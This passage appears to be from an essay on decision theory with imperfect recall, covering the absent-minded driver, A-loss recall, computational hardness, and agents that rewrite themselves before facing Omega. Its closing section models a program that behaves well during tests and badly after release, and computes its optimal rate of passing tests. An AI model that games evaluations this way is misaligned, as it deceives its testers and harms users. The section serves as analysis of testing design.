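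She could escape if she could choose both presses when she makes the first. Whether this freedom is safe depends on what she forgets. Here she forgets only her own act, so the game has A-loss recall, which means that every gap in a player's memory comes from forgetting her own acts. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) reports that in these games the plans an agent never wants to revise are the same as the best advance plans. The example shows that this holds only if she may revise her later acts together with her present one. In Halpern and Pass's game, she forgets how the coin landed, so the game doesn't have A-loss recall, and no plan survives such revisions. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) gives two methods for converting games into ones with A-loss recall if no player visits an information set twice.

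### A driver with an opponent

When other players respond to the agent, the hybrid rule may have no equilibrium at all. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, describe an absent-minded driver who is running from a policeman. He waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the second, and a camera at the second exit always catches her. If she continues with probability *p* at each exit and he waits at the first with probability *q*, she escapes with probability

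*p*²*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Whatever *q* is, this is highest when she either always leaves or always continues. A driver who follows the hybrid rule therefore chooses one or the other. But if the policeman knows which, he waits for her there, and she then wants to switch.

Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if players control only their present act, as they do under CDT. But in this game, one such equilibrium is absurd. The driver always leaves at the first exit, and the policeman always waits there. She knows he will catch her, but expects that if she continued now, she would leave at the second exit, where the camera would catch her. Under the hybrid rule, she would see that she is certain to escape if she always continues.

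### How hard it is to find a good plan

If an agent remembers everything, a computer can find her best plan efficiently, even in large games. If she forgets, the problem is NP-hard, which means that every known method that solves all cases can take impractically long on large games. Finding a plan that is only slightly below the best is also NP-hard.

Equilibria are easier to find. For the hybrid rule, *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a method that goes through the information sets in turn and chooses the best behaviour at each while holding the rest fixed. Every change raises the advance value, so the process eventually stops. It is efficient for moderate precision if each information set offers only a few acts, but it may take very many steps for high precision. Equilibria under CDT with thirding are easier still, because the agent can check one by considering only a switch to each unrandomised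 act. Under the hybrid rule, the agent must also consider mixtures. In the game with L, C and R, for example, a mixture is better than C even though no unrandomised act is.

The difference is larger when there are several players. On standard assumptions, even deciding whether the hybrid rule has an equilibrium is harder than the problems in NP. Finding a causal equilibrium is about as hard as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium. *Imperfect-Recall Games* asks whether causal reasoning is therefore more suitable for agents with limited computing power, but leaves the question open. Causal equilibria are easier to find partly because CDT accepts more plans, including very bad ones.

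*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. It compares several ways of solving 61 test problems. A commercial program that guarantees the best plan finished only on small problems. The other methods improve a plan step by step until it is a causal equilibrium. In the reported examples where the commercial program finished, these methods found equally good plans. But in one randomly generated problem with about 35,000 decision points and outcomes, they stopped at plans worth between 0.92 and 0.95, although the commercial program had found one worth 1.00 before it ran out of time. The paper also constructs a problem in which all the step-by-step methods end at a plan arbitrarily far below the best.

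The method also matters. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves in the direction of steepest improvement, reached the best value found by any method in 44% of the problems. Regret matching, which shifts probability towards acts that would have done better so far, reached it in about 70%.

### Rewriting oneself before the evidence arrives

Suppose an agent who follows the hybrid rule can rewrite her own decision procedure. What she would choose can be inferred from the rule's formula, though it isn't a theorem from the game-theory papers. Before Omega tells her how its coin landed, she hasn't dropped either world. If her act at that point is to choose a program that will govern everything she does later, the hybrid rule has her rank programs by their full advance value, so she installs the best advance plan, which pays in the mugging. This avoids every failure in the table that lies ahead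 of her, because she still counts the worlds she would later have dropped and chooses all her later acts together.

After she hears "tails", she no longer has this reason. Installing a program that pays Omega would now cost her $100 in the only world she still considers possible, so she doesn't install it. If she had signed a contract earlier that forced her to pay, she would spend up to $100 to get out of it. But if she had rewritten herself to pay, she wouldn't want to undo the change, because she would no longer be judging by the hybrid rule.

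The time at which she rewrites herself therefore permanently affects her decisions. Suppose she learns on Monday that one Omega's coin landed tails, rewrites herself on Tuesday, and learns on Wednesday that a second Omega's coin also landed tails. She refuses to pay the first Omega but pays the second, while a fully updateless agent who kept her original probabilities would pay both. Similarly, an agent who saw a blue sky before she rewrote herself would never pay the Omega that would have turned it green.

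The time when she learns something matters, not the time when it happens. Even if the second Omega tossed its coin and made its prediction on Sunday, she still installs a program that pays, because doing so is good evidence that Omega predicted payment. A CDT agent wouldn't install it unless she thought she might be Omega's simulation, because nothing she does on Tuesday can change a prediction made on Sunday.

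She may also decide to keep the hybrid rule. If she expects to face only problems like the absent-minded driver's or Beauty's tickets, she gains nothing by rewriting herself. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that she will meet Omega, becoming someone who pays is worth about half a cent, which may be less than the cost of the change. She has to find the best advance plan before she can install it, and finding it is the hardest of the three computing problems. She might settle for an approximate plan, or for a general instruction to work out later what her present self would have wanted.

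### When rewriting works as memory

An agent who rewrites herself after seeing some evidence can sometimes do better than the best advance plan. In Halpern and Pass's game, suppose that she can install "press L" when she sees she is on the left and "press R" when she sees she is on the right. She then continues both times and averages

1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 4 = 3.5

which is more than the 3 she could get from the original plan. She hasn't found a better way to choose, however. Her new program preserves what she saw, so she no longer faces the same game. Halpern and Pass credit Joseph Halpern with a similar point from 1997: if an agent always knows her current strategy and can change it, she knows more than her information sets imply.

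The driver with the policeman can use the same trick. Before she sets out, she tosses a coin once and programs herself either to leave at every exit or to continue at every exit. If the policeman can't see the result, she escapes half the time wherever he waits.

Better memory can't lower the value of an agent's best plan when she faces only chance, since she can ignore what she remembers. When she faces other players, she might be better off forgetting. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that giving one of two players perfect memory can reduce both players' equilibrium payoffs to an arbitrarily small fraction of what they were.

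### If she cannot rewrite herself

An agent who can't bind her later self can only predict what she will do and prepare for it. She can put money in escrow, refuse to look at her number, or turn down a bet on Sunday because she knows which bet she will accept on waking. Lambert and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a player can form a new plan at any time but can't commit herself to carrying it out. An agent in this position still does worse than the best advance plan in the cases the table marks as failures. Whether that makes her irrational depends on whether a plan she never adopted has authority over her, and DiGiovanni denies that it does.

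An agent who accepts that she should follow the plan may still be unable to. Halpern and Pass change their game so that, in the right situation, L gives −6 and R gives 3. The two situations are now mirror images, and there are two best plans, each worth 2.5. In one, she continues only on the left and presses L, and in the other, she continues only on the right and presses R. When she reaches the buttons, she can't find out which plan she chose by working out the best plan again. If she expects to press at random, continuing is worth 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 6 = −1.5, so she stops in both situations and gets 2. She needs to remember her choice or have a fixed way of breaking ties.

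The conflict between committing and reconsidering may also depend on how much computation reduces an agent's utility. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) studies agents who lose utility when they compute and may therefore choose to forget. It distinguishes equilibria in which a player commits to a strategy at the start from those in which she can reconsider at every information set. The two kinds differ in ordinary games of imperfect recall, but under natural assumptions they coincide when computation reduces utility.

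### Software that runs in many places

Tewolde and colleagues think these questions matter for software because its designers often have good reasons to make it forget. A medical program that looks for blood donors might have to delete what it learns about unsuitable candidates. Copies of a program that recommends content on many phones may have no contact with each other during the day, and if they all chose the same content, the designers would learn little. The designers can also choose a plan before the program observes anything, so they are in the position of the agent who can still rewrite herself.

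Testing is another reason. A program that can tell a test from real use can behave well only while its testers are watching, as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests. Tewolde and colleagues therefore consider a program that can't tell the two apart and doesn't remember earlier tests. In their simplest example, the tester runs up to two tests, each with probability 4/5, and releases the program only if it behaves well in all of them. The program gets 10 for behaving badly after release, 1 for behaving well after release, and nothing if it fails a test. If it behaves well with probability *g* at every decision, its expected payoff is

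(0.2 + 0.16*g* + 0.64*g*²) × (10 − 9*g*)

The first factor is the probability of release. There is only one information set, so the hybrid rule leads to the best advance plan, which is worth about 2.43 and has the program behave well with probability about 0.55. Under CDT with thirding, the program can also settle on always behaving badly, which is worth 2, because if it expects to fail any other test, passing the present one gains it too little to be worthwhile.

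The best advance plan for the program is slightly worse for the tester than a program that always behaves badly. A program that always behaves badly fails its first test 80% of the time, so it does harm after release in 20% of cases. One that follows the best advance plan does harm in about 22% of cases because it passes the tests more often.
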